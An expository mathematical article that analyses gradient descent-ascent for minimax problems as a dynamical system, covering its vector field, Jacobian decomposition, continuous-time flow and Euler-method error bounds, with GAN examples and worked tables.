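# Gradient descent-ascent as a dynamical system: vector field, Jacobian and continuous-time limit

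## Minimax problems and the simultaneous gradient update

Gradient descent-ascent (GDA) is an iterative method for minimax problems, in which one set of variables should make a function small while another set should make the same function large. In symbols the problem is

min over x, max over y of f(x, y),

where x and y are vectors of real numbers, possibly millions of entries long, and f returns a single number. It describes a game between two players. The first controls x and pays f(x, y) to the second, who controls y, so one player's loss is the other's gain. Read from the outside in, the formula asks for the x whose worst case, the largest value f can reach once y has responded, is as small as possible. GDA goes about this in the most direct way available: it moves x a little downhill and y a little uphill, both at once, and repeats. To treat the method as a dynamical system is to ask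 where the resulting sequence of points goes, and whether it settles down, circles or runs away.

The best-known use in machine learning is the generative adversarial network (GAN), which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014). Here x holds the parameters of a generator, a neural network that turns random noise into, say, an image. The parameters y belong to a second network, the discriminator D, which looks at an image and returns its estimate of the probability that the image is real. The function f is

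average of log D(real image) + average of log(1 − D(generated image)).

The discriminator raises f by giving real images high probabilities and generated ones low probabilities, and the generator lowers f by producing images to which the discriminator gives high probabilities. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police. They proved that if the two networks could represent any function, then at the solution the generator would reproduce the data distribution exactly and the discriminator would output 1/2 everywhere. Another standard use is adversarial training, where x is a classifier and y is the noise an opponent adds to its inputs to make it misclassify them.

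Most image generators are now diffusion models, which produce a picture by removing noise in many steps, but their training still uses adversarial losses. The two main uses, according to Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Adversarial Training for Pixel Diffusion*, are training the decoder that turns a compressed representation into pixels and distillation, which compresses a many-step model into one that needs only a few steps. For video, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *AAD-1*, trained a generator that produces each chunk in a single step against a discriminator that scores the whole clip at once. They found direct adversarial training unstable, and first used other objectives to bring the generator close to a good model.

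These systems are trained on a slightly different game from the one written above. Early in training, a good discriminator confidently rejects every generated image, and the term log(1 − D) then gives the generator almost no gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested that the generator maximise log D(generated image) instead, and Li and colleagues do the same. The two players then no longer share one f, so theory that assumes a single shared f is a simplified model of GAN training. However, Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018) note in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* that the points where both players' gradients are zero stay the same.

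### The update

The gradient of f with respect to x, written ∇x f, is the list of slopes of f along each entry of x while y stays fixed. It points in the direction in which f rises fastest, so a step against it lowers f, provided the step is short enough. With ∇y f defined in the same way, one GDA update is

x_next = x − η ∇x f(x, y)

y_next = y + η ∇y f(x, y),

where the step size η is a small positive number. Both lines use the old x and the old y. In the alternating version, the second line uses x_next, and some authors apply the name GDA to that version too. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) observes that people who train GANs mostly alternate, while much of the theory concerns simultaneous updates. From here on, GDA means the simultaneous update.

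It is convenient to stack the two players into one point z = (x, y) and the two gradients into one vector, with the sign of the second reversed:

F(z) = (∇x f, −∇y f).

The two lines then become one map, z_next = z − ηF(z), and running the algorithm means applying this map again and again.

The simplest interesting example has one number per player and f(x, y) = xy. The slope in x is y and the slope in y is x, so the update is x_next = x − ηy and y_next = y + ηx. Starting from (1, 0) with η = 0.1, three steps give:

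| Step | x | y | Distance from (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 − 0.1 · 0 = 1 | 0 + 0.1 · 1 = 0.1 | 1.0050 |
| 2 | 1 − 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.99 | 0.1 + 0.1 · 1 = 0.2 | 1.0100 |
| 3 | 0.99 − 0.1 · 0.2 = 0.97 | 0.2 + 0.1 · 0.99 = 0.299 | 1.0150 |

The only solution of this minimax problem is (0, 0): for any other x, the second player can make xy as large as desired. Yet the iterates move away from it. Squaring and adding the two update lines shows why the growth never stops. The cross terms cancel, leaving

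x_next² + y_next² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²),

an identity that Gidel and colleagues use to prove that the iterates diverge. With η = 0.1 the distance grows by about half a percent per step, which looks harmless, but after 1,000 steps it is about 145. A smaller η slows the escape without preventing it, because 1 + η² exceeds 1 for every step size. Gidel and colleagues also show that alternating updates on the same function stay bounded, though they do not converge to (0, 0) either.

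### Some calculus and linear algebra

The gradient of f gives its slopes, and the second derivatives describe how those slopes change. In a minimax problem, the second derivatives are grouped into blocks by player. The block f_xx describes how the slope in x changes as x moves, which is the curvature of f in the first player's variables, and f_yy does the same for y. The mixed block f_xy describes how the slope in x changes as y moves, so it measures how strongly each player's move affects the other's slope. The blocks are numbers if each player controls a single number, and matrices otherwise. Together they make up the Hessian, the full matrix of second derivatives of f.

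A fixed point of a map is a point that the map sends to itself. For GDA, this requires ηF(z) = 0, hence F(z) = 0, so the fixed points are exactly the critical points, where both gradients vanish. The step size does not change these points, but it can affect whether the iterates converge to them.

A differential equation gives the velocity of a moving point as a function of its position, and a solution is the path the point follows. Shrinking the steps of GDA suggests the equation dz/dt = −F(z), whose solutions make up the flow. For f = xy, the equation is dx/dt = −y, dy/dt = x, and the path from (1, 0) is (cos t, sin t), so the point circles the origin forever at distance 1. GDA moves outwards on the same function because each step is a straight line tangent to the circle through its current point.

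We can determine such behaviour from eigenvalues without solving the equations. A number λ is an eigenvalue of a square matrix M if some non-zero vector v satisfies Mv = λv, so that M only stretches, shrinks or reverses v. Under the linear differential equation dz/dt = Mz, a point that starts on the line through the origin and v stays on that line. Its distance from the origin is proportional to e^(λt), so it grows if λ is positive and decays if λ is negative.

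Some matrices turn every real vector away from its own line, and their eigenvalues are complex numbers α + iβ, where i² = −1. The standard case is

dx/dt = αx − βy, dy/dt = βx + αy,

with eigenvalues α + iβ and α − iβ. Its solutions turn about the origin at β radians per unit of time while their distance from it changes as e^(αt). The real part therefore gives growth or decay, and the imaginary part gives rotation. The flow of xy is the case α = 0, β = 1, pure rotation. For a map applied step by step the test is different: what counts is whether the absolute value of λ is above or below 1.

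### Local Nash points

What should count as a solution? In game theory a Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither player gains by moving alone. Finding one is NP-hard for general f, which in practice means that no efficient method is known that works in every case, so researchers often settle for a local version. Following Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, a point (x\*, y\*) is a local Nash point if, for all x near x\* and all y near y\*,

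f(x\*, y) ≤ f(x\*, y\*) ≤ f(x, y\*).

With y held at y\*, x\* is a local minimum of f, and with x held at x\*, y\* is a local maximum, so the usual tests from one-player optimisation apply to each player separately. The first-order condition is that both gradients vanish. The second-order necessary condition is that f does not curve downwards in any direction of x (f_xx is positive semidefinite) or upwards in any direction of y (f_yy is negative semidefinite). A critical point where f curves strictly upwards in every direction of x and strictly downwards in every direction of y is a local Nash point, which Jin and colleagues call strict. *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria* (2020) credits a 2013 paper by Ratliff and co-workers with the first such characterisation for continuous games.

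These conditions depend only on each player's own curvature and don't involve the mixed block f_xy, although this coupling also affects the path of GDA near a local Nash point. A local Nash point may not exist. Jin and colleagues give the example f = sin(x + y), where f_xx and f_yy are equal everywhere. At every critical point, both are 1 or both are −1, so one player always has the wrong curvature. Jin and colleagues also argue that GANs and adversarial training are games in which x moves first and y responds. For these games, they define local minimax points, a broader class than local Nash points.

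Many papers, such as *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games* (2020), call a local Nash point a saddle point or a local saddle. In the study of differential equations, a saddle is an equilibrium that attracts along some directions and repels along others. A point can be a saddle in either sense without being one in the other. The graph of f = x² − y² is saddle-shaped and the origin is a local Nash point, but the flow is dx/dt = −2x, dy/dt = −2y, so every trajectory converges to the origin in a straight line. The graph of f = x² + y² is a bowl, but its flow, dx/dt = −2x, dy/dt = 2y, has a saddle at the origin in the differential-equations sense.

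### The coupled quadratic

One family of functions is enough to show most of what GDA does near a critical point:

f(x, y) = (a/2)x² + bxy − (c/2)y²,

with one number per player. Its second derivatives are f_xx = a, f_xy = b and f_yy = −c. The constants a and c are the players' own curvatures, with signs chosen so that a positive value suits the player concerned, and b is the coupling. The origin is always a critical point. It is a local Nash point exactly when a and c are both at least zero, and a strict one when both are positive. Near a critical point of any smooth f with one variable per player, the second-order Taylor approximation has this form, apart from a constant and a shift of the origin.

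The GDA update is

x_next = x − η(ax + by), y_next = y + η(bx − cy).

Setting a = c = 0 and b = 1 recovers xy and its outward spiral. With a = b = c = 1, again starting from (1, 0) with η = 0.1, the first three steps lead to (0.9, 0.1), (0.8, 0.18) and (0.702, 0.242), at distances of about 0.906, 0.820 and 0.743 from the origin. The coupling still rotates the point, but the curvature pulls it in faster than the finite step pushes it out.

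### Origins in economics

That contrast between coupling and curvature predates neural-network training by decades. *A Gradient Method for Approximating Saddle Points and Constrained Maxima* (Arrow and Hurwicz, 1951), a memorandum for the RAND Corporation, describes a game in which one player, X, moves "uphill" to maximise and the other, Y, moves against the gradient to minimise. It models the game as a system of differential equations in which no variable may fall below zero. If the roles are exchanged, the system is dz/dt = −F(z) wherever all variables are above zero.

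The gradient process had an economic motive. To maximise social utility with limited inputs, one can seek a local Nash point of a function of activity levels and prices. The process can then be interpreted as a decentralised economy: plant managers expand an activity while its marginal value exceeds its marginal cost, and price-setters respond to excess demand. Managers need to know only their own technology and the announced prices.

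Arrow and Hurwicz knew that this "naive" method oscillates when the payoff is linear in each player's variables, as xy is, and cited earlier work by the economist Paul Samuelson. To fix this, they altered the function so that it curves strictly in X while staying linear in Y. They proved that, under some technical conditions, X(t) then converges to the solution from any starting position close enough to it. In the coupled quadratic, this corresponds to a > 0 and c = 0, so curvature for one player can be enough for convergence.

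Researchers turned the equations into algorithms within the decade. Kose (1956), in *Solutions of Saddle Value Problems by Differential Equations*, reported building a practical analog computer for solving programming problems. Arrow and Hurwicz (1957), in *On Gradient Methods for Approaching Constrained Maxima*, included an appendix by T. Marschak on runs with a digital machine. Marschak warned that simple finite steps may move further and further from the true path unless they are very small, and that steps this small might make convergence too slow to be useful. Marschak therefore used a more accurate scheme.

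Uzawa's *Iterative Methods for Concave Programming*, a chapter in his 1958 book with Arrow and Hurwicz, directly analyses the discrete update, which is GDA with negative values reset to zero. For a strictly concave objective with concave constraints, Uzawa proved that a small enough step brings the iterates within any chosen distance of the solution set and keeps them there. The permitted step depends on the starting point and the chosen distance, and the theorem does not guarantee exact convergence at a fixed step size.

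Some fields still name the differential equation after Arrow, Hurwicz and Uzawa. For example, *The proximal augmented Lagrangian method for nonsmooth composite optimization* (2016) calls it the Arrow–Hurwicz–Uzawa gradient flow. In machine learning, *Controlled-Minimax* (2026) starts from the same pair of equations and treats them as a standard continuous-time model of GDA.

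## The vector field and its Jacobian

For any f with continuous second derivatives, F = (∇x f, −∇y f) is a vector field that assigns a vector to every point z = (x, y), and GDA steps in the direction −F(z). The minus sign makes both players minimisers, because maximising f over y is the same as minimising −f, whose gradient in y is −∇y f. Each half of F is therefore the gradient of one player's own loss. Without the minus sign, F would be the ordinary gradient ∇f, and the update would be gradient descent on f in both variables. Sign conventions vary between papers. *The Numerics of GANs* (Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger, 2017) has both players maximise, so its field is −F.

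Reversing the sign of some entries of a vector does not change its length, so F and ∇f vanish at the same points. Minima, maxima and saddle-shaped points of f are therefore all fixed points of GDA, and the minus sign affects only how nearby points move.

### Three fields in the plane

The coupled quadratic contains the two basic patterns and their mixture:

| f | Velocity of the flow, −F | Path from (1, 0) |
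|---|---|---|
| x²/2 − y²/2 | (−x, −y) | (e^(−t), 0) |
| xy | (−y, x) | (cos t, sin t) |
| x²/2 − y²/2 + xy | (−x − y, x − y) | e^(−t) (cos t, sin t) |

In the top row, every arrow points at the origin. For xy, every arrow is perpendicular to the line from the origin, and its length equals its distance from the origin. Adding two functions adds their fields, so the arrows of the sum point at 45 degrees between inwards and sideways. The resulting path spirals inwards, getting about 535 times closer to the origin with each full turn.

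The first two functions have the same graph, rotated by 45 degrees, as Seung (2019) points out in *Convergence of gradient descent-ascent analyzed as a Newtonian dynamical system with dissipation*. With u = (x + y)/√2 and v = (x − y)/√2, the product uv equals x²/2 − y²/2. Under gradient descent, rotating a function's graph only rotates the paths. Under GDA, it can change convergence into endless circling, because a rotation that mixes x with y changes which directions each player controls and so produces a different game.

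### The Jacobian, block by block

The Jacobian J collects the first derivatives of F. Differentiating the top half, ∇x f, gives f_xx in the x directions and f_xy in the y directions. The bottom half, −∇y f, gives −f_yx and −f_yy.

| | Derivative in x | Derivative in y |
|---|---|---|
| ∇x f | f_xx | f_xy |
| −∇y f | −f_yx | −f_yy |

The order of differentiation does not matter, so f_yx is the transpose of f_xy and the Hessian of f is symmetric. In J, each off-diagonal block is the negative transpose of the other, because the minus sign in F applies to only one of them.

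Any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric matrix, which equals its own transpose, and an antisymmetric one, which equals minus its transpose. For J these are S = (J + Jᵀ)/2 and A = (J − Jᵀ)/2, where ᵀ marks the transpose, and the blocks separate cleanly:

- S has block rows (f_xx, 0) and (0, −f_yy), which is each player's own curvature.
- A has block rows (0, f_xy) and (−f_yx, 0), which is the coupling between the players.

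The two parts act differently on distance. For any vector u, the number uᵀAu equals its own transpose, uᵀAᵀu, which is −uᵀAu. It must therefore be zero, and uᵀJu = uᵀSu. Vater, Foglia and colleagues (2025), in *A low-rank symplectic gradient adjustment method for computing Nash equilibria*, apply this to the linearised flow dz/dt = −Jz, which approximates the flow near a critical point when z denotes the displacement from that point. They obtain

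½ d|z|²/dt = −zᵀSz.

In the coupled quadratic the right-hand side is −ax² − cy², which does not depend on b. At a local Nash point the objective has no negative curvature in the minimising player's variables and no positive curvature in the maximising player's, so S is positive semidefinite (zᵀSz is never negative) and the linearised flow never moves away from the point. Mescheder and colleagues also prove a converse for zero-sum games: a critical point where S is positive definite (zᵀSz is positive for every non-zero z) is a local Nash point.

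Coupling also affects convergence. When a = 1 and c = 0, the distance is momentarily constant on the y-axis because the second player has no curvature. The point stays there if b = 0, but a nonzero b moves it off the axis, where the first player's curvature reduces the distance. The eigenvalues of J, which determine stability, depend on S and A together.

### When F is a gradient

Gradient descent on a single function g follows the field ∇g, whose Jacobian is the Hessian of g and therefore symmetric. F can be the gradient of any function only if the players do not interact.

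Suppose F = ∇φ for some function φ. Then J is the Hessian of φ, so it is symmetric and A = 0. A contains only f_xy and its transpose, so f_xy must be zero everywhere.

Conversely, suppose f_xy = 0 everywhere. The slope of f in x then does not change with y, so moving from 0 to x changes f by the same amount whatever y is:

f(x, y) − f(0, y) = f(x, 0) − f(0, 0).

If f(x, y) = g(x) + h(y), with g(x) = f(x, 0) and h(y) = f(0, y) − f(0, 0), then the field F = (∇g, −∇h) is the gradient of φ(x, y) = g(x) − h(y). GDA then simultaneously runs two independent gradient descents, one on g in x and one on −h in y.

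*Metric-Gradient Projection for Stable Multi-Agent Policy Learning* (Zhang, Imani and colleagues, 2026) states the general fact behind this, which is that every gradient field has a symmetric Jacobian, and that every field with a symmetric Jacobian is a gradient field on any simply connected open region (one where every loop can be shrunk to a point). For example, the velocity (−y, x) of the flow of xy is not a gradient field. If it were the gradient of some function, that function would increase by 2π over one counterclockwise trip around the unit circle, but it must have the same value at the end as at the start.

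### What is lost without a potential

Under the flow of gradient descent, dz/dt = −∇g, the value of g changes at the rate −|∇g|². It falls until the point reaches a critical point, so g measures progress, and the path can never return to a place it has left. For GDA the chain rule gives

df/dt = −|∇x f|² + |∇y f|².

The first player pushes f down and the second pushes it up, so at any moment f falls if the first player's slope is steeper and rises if the second's is. On the circular path of xy, f = cos t sin t, which rises and falls twice in every turn while the distance from the solution stays constant. The value of f therefore does not show whether training is making progress. Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues (2019) raise the same problem for GANs in *Differentiable Game Mechanics*, saying that the generator and discriminator losses are not a useful guide to image quality.

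Cycles are also no longer ruled out. Some function other than f may still decrease along every path, which would rule them out, but that function has to be found. Mescheder and colleagues point to a related difference in the eigenvalues. A symmetric matrix has only real eigenvalues, whereas J can have complex ones, which cause rotation.

For a bilinear function f = xᵀBy, where B is a fixed matrix, both players' curvatures are zero, so S = 0 and J = A at every point. Since zᵀAz = 0, the distance from the origin never changes. Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues (2018) analyse this example in *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* using the singular value decomposition, which rotates each player's axes separately until B is diagonal, with non-negative entries σ₁, σ₂ and so on. The game then splits into independent games σᵢxᵢyᵢ, and each pair of coordinates (xᵢ, yᵢ) circles the origin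 at σᵢ radians per unit of time. Coordinates without a partner, or with σᵢ = 0, stay fixed. If two pairs move at speeds whose ratio is irrational, the combined path never closes, although each pair keeps circling.

The flow of a bilinear game also preserves volume. The volume of a small cloud of starting points changes at a relative rate equal to the sum of the diagonal entries of −J. The coupling blocks lie off the diagonal, so only the players' own curvatures can change the volume, and these are zero for bilinear f. In the third example above the rate is −2, which matches a spiral that shrinks as e^(−t) in both directions. A flow can preserve volume without circling. For the bowl f = x² + y², the contraction in x exactly offsets the expansion in y, so the cloud keeps its area while it stretches into a thin strip.

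### Potential and Hamiltonian games

Balduzzi and colleagues make the same split for any number of players. Each player controls its own block of variables and has its own loss, the field stacks the gradients of these losses, and the field's Jacobian is again S + A. They call this matrix the game's Hessian, but Letcher and colleagues rename it the Jacobian in the later journal paper. A game with A = 0 everywhere is called a potential game, an older term from economics, and its field is the gradient of a single function φ. Balduzzi and colleagues coined the name Hamiltonian game for a game with S = 0 everywhere, after the equations of classical mechanics in which a quantity such as energy stays constant.

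When both players share a single f, the game is a potential game only if f = g(x) + h(y). It is Hamiltonian only if f_xx and f_yy both vanish everywhere, so that f is bilinear apart from linear terms and a constant. Most minimax problems are neither. Games can also be zero-sum without being Hamiltonian, or the reverse, and Balduzzi and colleagues give an example of each. The function f = x² + y² defines a zero-sum game that is a potential game, with potential x² − y², rather than a Hamiltonian one. Two players with the losses x(y − b) and −(x − a)y, for constants a and b, have a Hamiltonian game whose losses do not sum to zero. Its flow circles the point (a, b).

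The conserved quantity in a Hamiltonian game is H = ½|F|². In any game its gradient is JᵀF, so along the flow

dH/dt = −FᵀJF = −FᵀSF,

which is zero if S = 0. For xy, H is half the squared distance from the origin, and its conservation is the reason for the circles. Descending H itself, instead of following F, would lead straight to the solution.

Descent on H works poorly in other games, because H is smallest wherever F = 0, whether or not that critical point is worth finding. In an example from Letcher and colleagues, both players try to minimise the same upside-down bowl, and descent on H takes them to the top of the bowl. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore proposed symplectic gradient adjustment, which replaces F by F + wAᵀF for a small weight w and so uses only the coupling part of the Jacobian. In a potential game the extra term vanishes. For xy it equals w(x, y), which bends the circles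 into an inward spiral. In a toy GAN experiment by Letcher and colleagues, with data in 16 clusters, plain simultaneous updates failed and the adjusted ones converged quickly. The adjustment needs two additional backward passes through the networks per step. Vater and colleagues replace the mixed derivatives with a running estimate built from gradients alone. On a small neural-network task, this reached similar losses in less time than a version of the adjustment that assembles the mixed blocks in full. The implementation by Letcher and colleagues avoids assembling them, and the comparison did not include it.

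Gradient descent can fail to converge to an equilibrium even in a potential game, although Balduzzi and colleagues describe potential games as exactly those where gradient descent converges. Vater and colleagues give a counterexample with losses x² + 3xy and y² + 3xy. The origin is a Nash equilibrium because each player's own curvature is positive, so neither gains by moving alone. But along the line y = −x, both players' losses and the potential, x² + y² + 3xy, fall with distance from the origin. Starting from any other point on that line, gradient descent multiplies the distance from the origin by 1 + η at every step.

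The name "generalized Helmholtz decomposition", which Balduzzi and colleagues gave the split, can also mislead. The classical Helmholtz theorem divides a field into a gradient field and a rotational one. The split of J instead divides a matrix at each point, and the resulting matrices need not be the Jacobians of any fields. For f = x²y, S has the entry 2y in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere. No field has this Jacobian, because its first component would have to change with x at the rate 2y and yet not depend on y. Letcher and colleagues say that the relation to the Hodge decomposition, a broader version of Helmholtz's theorem, is unclear.

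Zhang and colleagues look for the gradient field closest to the players' joint update, on average over the points that training visits, and follow only that field. In experiments with several reinforcement-learning agents, this improved stability and final reward. The method helps little in a purely rotational game. For the game xy, if the sampled points surround the origin evenly, the closest gradient field in the ordinary metric is zero, so the players would stop where they are.

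### The second-order equation

Differentiating the flow once more with respect to time gives an equation for acceleration:

d²z/dt² = −J(z) dz/dt.

For xy this reads d²x/dt² = −dy/dt, and since dy/dt = x, the result is d²x/dt² = −x. The same steps give d²y/dt² = −y. Each is the equation of a harmonic oscillator, a weight on a frictionless spring. For the whole coupled quadratic, eliminating y leaves

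d²x/dt² = −(a + c) dx/dt − (b² + ac) x,

which is a spring with friction a + c and stiffness b² + ac. The players' curvatures supply the friction, and the coupling adds stiffness whatever its sign. If both constants are positive, the oscillation dies out.

Seung, who wrote the 2019 paper in 2007 and left it unpublished until then, extends this picture to general f. Seung splits the acceleration into three forces, with a number r that can be chosen freely:

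- r∇f, the force of a potential energy −rf, which Seung likens to an electric force
- −A dz/dt, which is always perpendicular to the velocity, like the force of a magnetic field on a moving charge
- a remainder, −(f_xx − r) dx/dt for x and (f_yy − r) dy/dt for y.

The electric and magnetic forces alone would conserve the total energy E = ½|dz/dt|² − rf. Its kinetic part is the H of Balduzzi and colleagues, because the speed of the flow is |F|. The remaining force acts as friction if, at every point, f_xx is greater than r in every direction of x and f_yy is less than r in every direction of y. E then decreases along every path that is not at rest, which makes it a Lyapunov function and rules out cycles. Seung proves that if the critical points are also isolated, every bounded path converges to a critical point.

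Kose and Uzawa had shown in the 1950s that the flow converges to a solution, if there is one, when f is strictly convex in x and strictly concave in y. Seung's condition requires only that f curve upwards more in x than in y, and it allows several critical points. In the coupled quadratic with a = 2, b = 2 and c = −1, f curves upwards in both players' variables, so the origin is not a local Nash point. The flow still converges to the origin, because the friction is 1 and the stiffness is 2, both positive. The theorem also proves this convergence, with any r between 1 and 2. For xy both curvatures are zero, so no r lies between them and the theorem does not apply, and the flow does not in fact converge. Ruling out paths that run off to infinity requires further assumptions, and as the quadratic example shows, the limit need not be a solution of the minimax problem.

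*Controlled-Minimax* (October 2026) starts from the same second-order equation and adds a friction force proportional to each player's velocity and a cross-coupling force of strength β between the players. It proves that the velocity decays exponentially if the friction coefficients are more than twice a bound on the second derivatives of f, and concludes that the critical point is exponentially stable.

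The conclusion does not follow. Every force in the equation vanishes at zero velocity, so a point at rest anywhere stays there, and the theorem guarantees only that motion stops. In an example with f = xy, friction coefficient 3 and β = 0, a point starts at (1, 0) with the velocity of the flow. Integrating the equations once shows that dx/dt + y + 3x stays at its initial value of 3, and dy/dt − x + 3y at its initial value of 0. As the velocities decay to zero, these equations become y + 3x = 3 and x = 3y. The point therefore comes to rest at (0.9, 0.3), hardly closer to the solution than where it started.

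The paper's algorithm also differs from the system in the theorem. It adds the control terms to the ordinary GDA step, where the friction coefficient λ only multiplies the step size by 1 − λ. The experiments use λ between 0.001 and 0.1, so friction has little effect. The cross terms have a larger effect, but on f = bxy they pull the point inwards only if β and b have opposite signs. Symplectic gradient adjustment avoids this problem by multiplying by f_xy itself, so the sign of b cancels.

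The algorithm improved image generation with StyleGAN2-ada, an established GAN. After seven days of training on faces, the best of nine settings lowered the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far generated images are from real ones, from 7.81 to 5.46. On small images the distance fell from 3.37 to 2.91, and one of the nine settings did worse than the baseline. The stability theorem cannot explain these gains because it covers neither this update nor convergence to a critical point.

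## The limit as the step size goes to zero

GDA moves in jumps and the flow moves continuously. To connect them, subtract z from both sides of the update z_next = z − ηF(z) and divide by η:

(z_next − z)/η = −F(z).

Suppose each step takes η units of time, so z_k is the position at time t = kη. The left side is then the average velocity during the step. As η goes to zero, it becomes the instantaneous velocity, and the equation becomes dz/dt = −F(z). *Second-Order Algorithms for Finding Local Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Games* (Gupta, Liu and colleagues, 2024) derives the flow from GDA by taking this limit, and *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* (Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry, 2018) does the same for any number of players.

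The same formula also gives a way to solve the differential equation approximately. Each step finds the velocity at the current point and follows it in a straight line for a time η. Leonhard Euler published this method in the eighteenth century, and it is still the simplest numerical method for differential equations. GDA is Euler's method applied to the flow, so the classical error analysis of Euler's method applies directly to GDA.

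### When the flow exists

The analysis needs F to be Lipschitz, meaning that for some constant L and all points z and w,

|F(z) − F(w)| ≤ L|z − w|.

For differentiable F, this is the same as requiring that J never stretches a vector by more than a factor of L. In the coupled quadratic, J is constant, so the condition always holds, and for xy, L = 1.

If F is Lipschitz, exactly one solution passes through each starting point, and it exists for all time. Two different paths therefore never cross or merge, and a path may approach a critical point but cannot reach it in finite time. GDA iterates from different starting points can merge, and they can reach a critical point in finitely many steps. For example, if f = x²/2 − y²/2 and η = 1, a single step takes every point to the origin.

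Many functions satisfy the condition only on bounded regions. With f = −x⁴/4, the first player's velocity is x³, and the path from x = 1 is 1/√(1 − 2t), which goes to infinity as t approaches 1/2. The GDA iterates grow very fast but are finite after any number of steps. If f has continuous second derivatives, the flow exists and is unique for as long as it stays in a bounded region. The error analysis then uses the value of L for a region that contains both the path and the iterates.

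### The error over a fixed time

*Ordinary differential equations*, a set of notes for a Cambridge course in numerical analysis, gives the standard proof that Euler's method converges. The proof uses L and another constant M, an upper bound on the length of d²z/dt² along the path up to time T. Since d²z/dt² = −J dz/dt = JF, we can take M to be L times the maximum of |F| on the path.

Consider first a single step that starts exactly on the path. The step follows the tangent while the path bends away from it, and by Taylor's theorem the gap after a time η is at most Mη²/2. Now let E_k be the distance between z_k and z(kη). At these two points F differs by at most L·E_k, so the next step enlarges the existing error by a factor of at most 1 + ηL and then adds a fresh one:

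E_(k+1) ≤ (1 + ηL)E_k + Mη²/2.

The initial error is zero. Summing the geometric series, and using 1 + ηL ≤ e^(ηL), gives for every step up to time T

E_k ≤ (ηM/2L)(e^(LT) − 1).

For fixed T, the right side is proportional to η, so the GDA iterates up to time T converge uniformly to the flow as the step size shrinks. T must be fixed before η goes to zero. If η is fixed and T grows instead, the right side grows exponentially and the bound soon becomes uninformative. Convergence of an algorithm concerns infinitely many steps at a given η, so the bound does not establish whether GDA converges.

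The function f = xy shows that this is more than a weakness of the proof. The flow from (1, 0) stays at distance 1 from the origin, while the distance of GDA grows to (1 + η²)^(k/2) after k steps, or about e^(ηT/2) at time T = kη:

| Step size | Distance at T = 10 | at T = 100 | at T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.64 | 145 | 4 × 10²¹ |
| 0.01 | 1.05 | 1.65 | 148 |
| 0.001 | 1.005 | 1.05 | 1.65 |
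| flow | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The order of the limits matters, because the distance approaches the flow's value of 1 as η goes to zero at fixed T (down each column) but grows without limit as T increases at fixed η (along each GDA row). The distance doubles after roughly 1.39/η² steps, which is about 139 steps for η = 0.1 and almost 14,000 for η = 0.01, so a short experiment with a small step could easily miss the divergence.

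The bound is also very loose in this example. For η = 0.1 and T = 10, with L = M = 1, it allows an error of 1,101, while the actual distance between GDA and the flow is 0.646. The formula requires more than a million steps to guarantee an error below 0.1 at T = 10, although about 530 are enough. Nearly all the looseness comes from the factor 1 + ηL, which allows old errors to grow as fast as the Lipschitz condition permits. On xy, one GDA step multiplies the distance between any two points by only √(1 + η²). Replacing 1 + ηL with this factor in the recursion lowers the bound at T = 10 to 0.6462, compared with a true distance of 0.6460.

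Replacing the factor in the recursion can also remove the time limit. For f = x²/2 − y²/2 + xy and η = 0.1, each GDA step multiplies the distance between two points by about 0.906, so earlier errors shrink as new ones are added. Starting from (1, 0), the same recursion then shows that GDA stays within 0.106 of the flow at all times. How far the flow can be trusted as an approximation to GDA over long times thus depends on whether the flow contracts.

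### Four algorithms with one limit

GDA is not the only algorithm that follows this flow. The extragradient method, which Korpelevich introduced in 1976, takes a trial GDA step, evaluates the gradients there, and applies them from the original point:

z_next = z − ηF(z − ηF(z)).

The proximal point method uses the gradients at its own destination, z_next = z − ηF(z_next), so every step requires solving an equation.

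Both methods, and alternating GDA as well, differ from simultaneous GDA only by a term of order η² per step:

- In the extragradient method, the trial point lies at distance η|F(z)| from z. F changes by at most ηL|F(z)| over that distance, and the update multiplies this change by η, so the difference from GDA is at most η²L|F(z)|.
- For the proximal point method, the same argument with z_next in place of the trial point gives η²L|F(z_next)|. For small η, F(z_next) is close to F(z).
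- Alternating GDA only replaces x by x_next in the second player's line. Since x_next is at distance η|∇x f| from x, the difference is at most η²L|∇x f|.

All four updates are therefore z − ηF(z) + O(η²), where O(η²) is a remainder of at most a constant times η² when η is small. *A Global Error Bound for One Step Methods* states that if the error of one step is at most Cη^(p+1), the error at a fixed time T is at most C(e^(KT) − 1)η^p/K, where K is the Lipschitz constant. Here p = 1, as for Euler's method, so the bound is proportional to η and all four algorithms converge to solutions of dz/dt = −F(z) as η goes to zero.

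*An O(s^r)-Resolution ODE Framework for Understanding Discrete-Time Algorithms* (Lu, 2020) derives this shared limit for simultaneous GDA, the extragradient method and the proximal point method. *A Gentle Introduction to Gradient-Based Optimization and Variational Inequalities for Machine Learning* (2023) adds optimistic GDA, which extrapolates from the previous gradient, and lookahead, which regularly pulls the iterates back towards an earlier point.

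An equation that describes so many algorithms cannot explain why one of them works and another fails. On xy, starting from (1, 0), the distances from the origin are:

| Algorithm | η = 0.1, T = 10 | η = 0.1, T = 100 | η = 0.01, T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous GDA | 1.64 | 145 | 1.05 |
| Alternating GDA | 0.98 to 1.03 | 0.98 to 1.03 | 0.998 to 1.003 |
| Extragradient | 0.61 | 0.007 | 0.95 |
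| Proximal point | 0.61 | 0.007 | 0.95 |
| Flow | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Alternating GDA has ranges because its updates leave x² − ηxy + y² exactly unchanged. The iterates therefore stay on an ellipse that is almost a circle, and their distance from the origin varies as they move around it.

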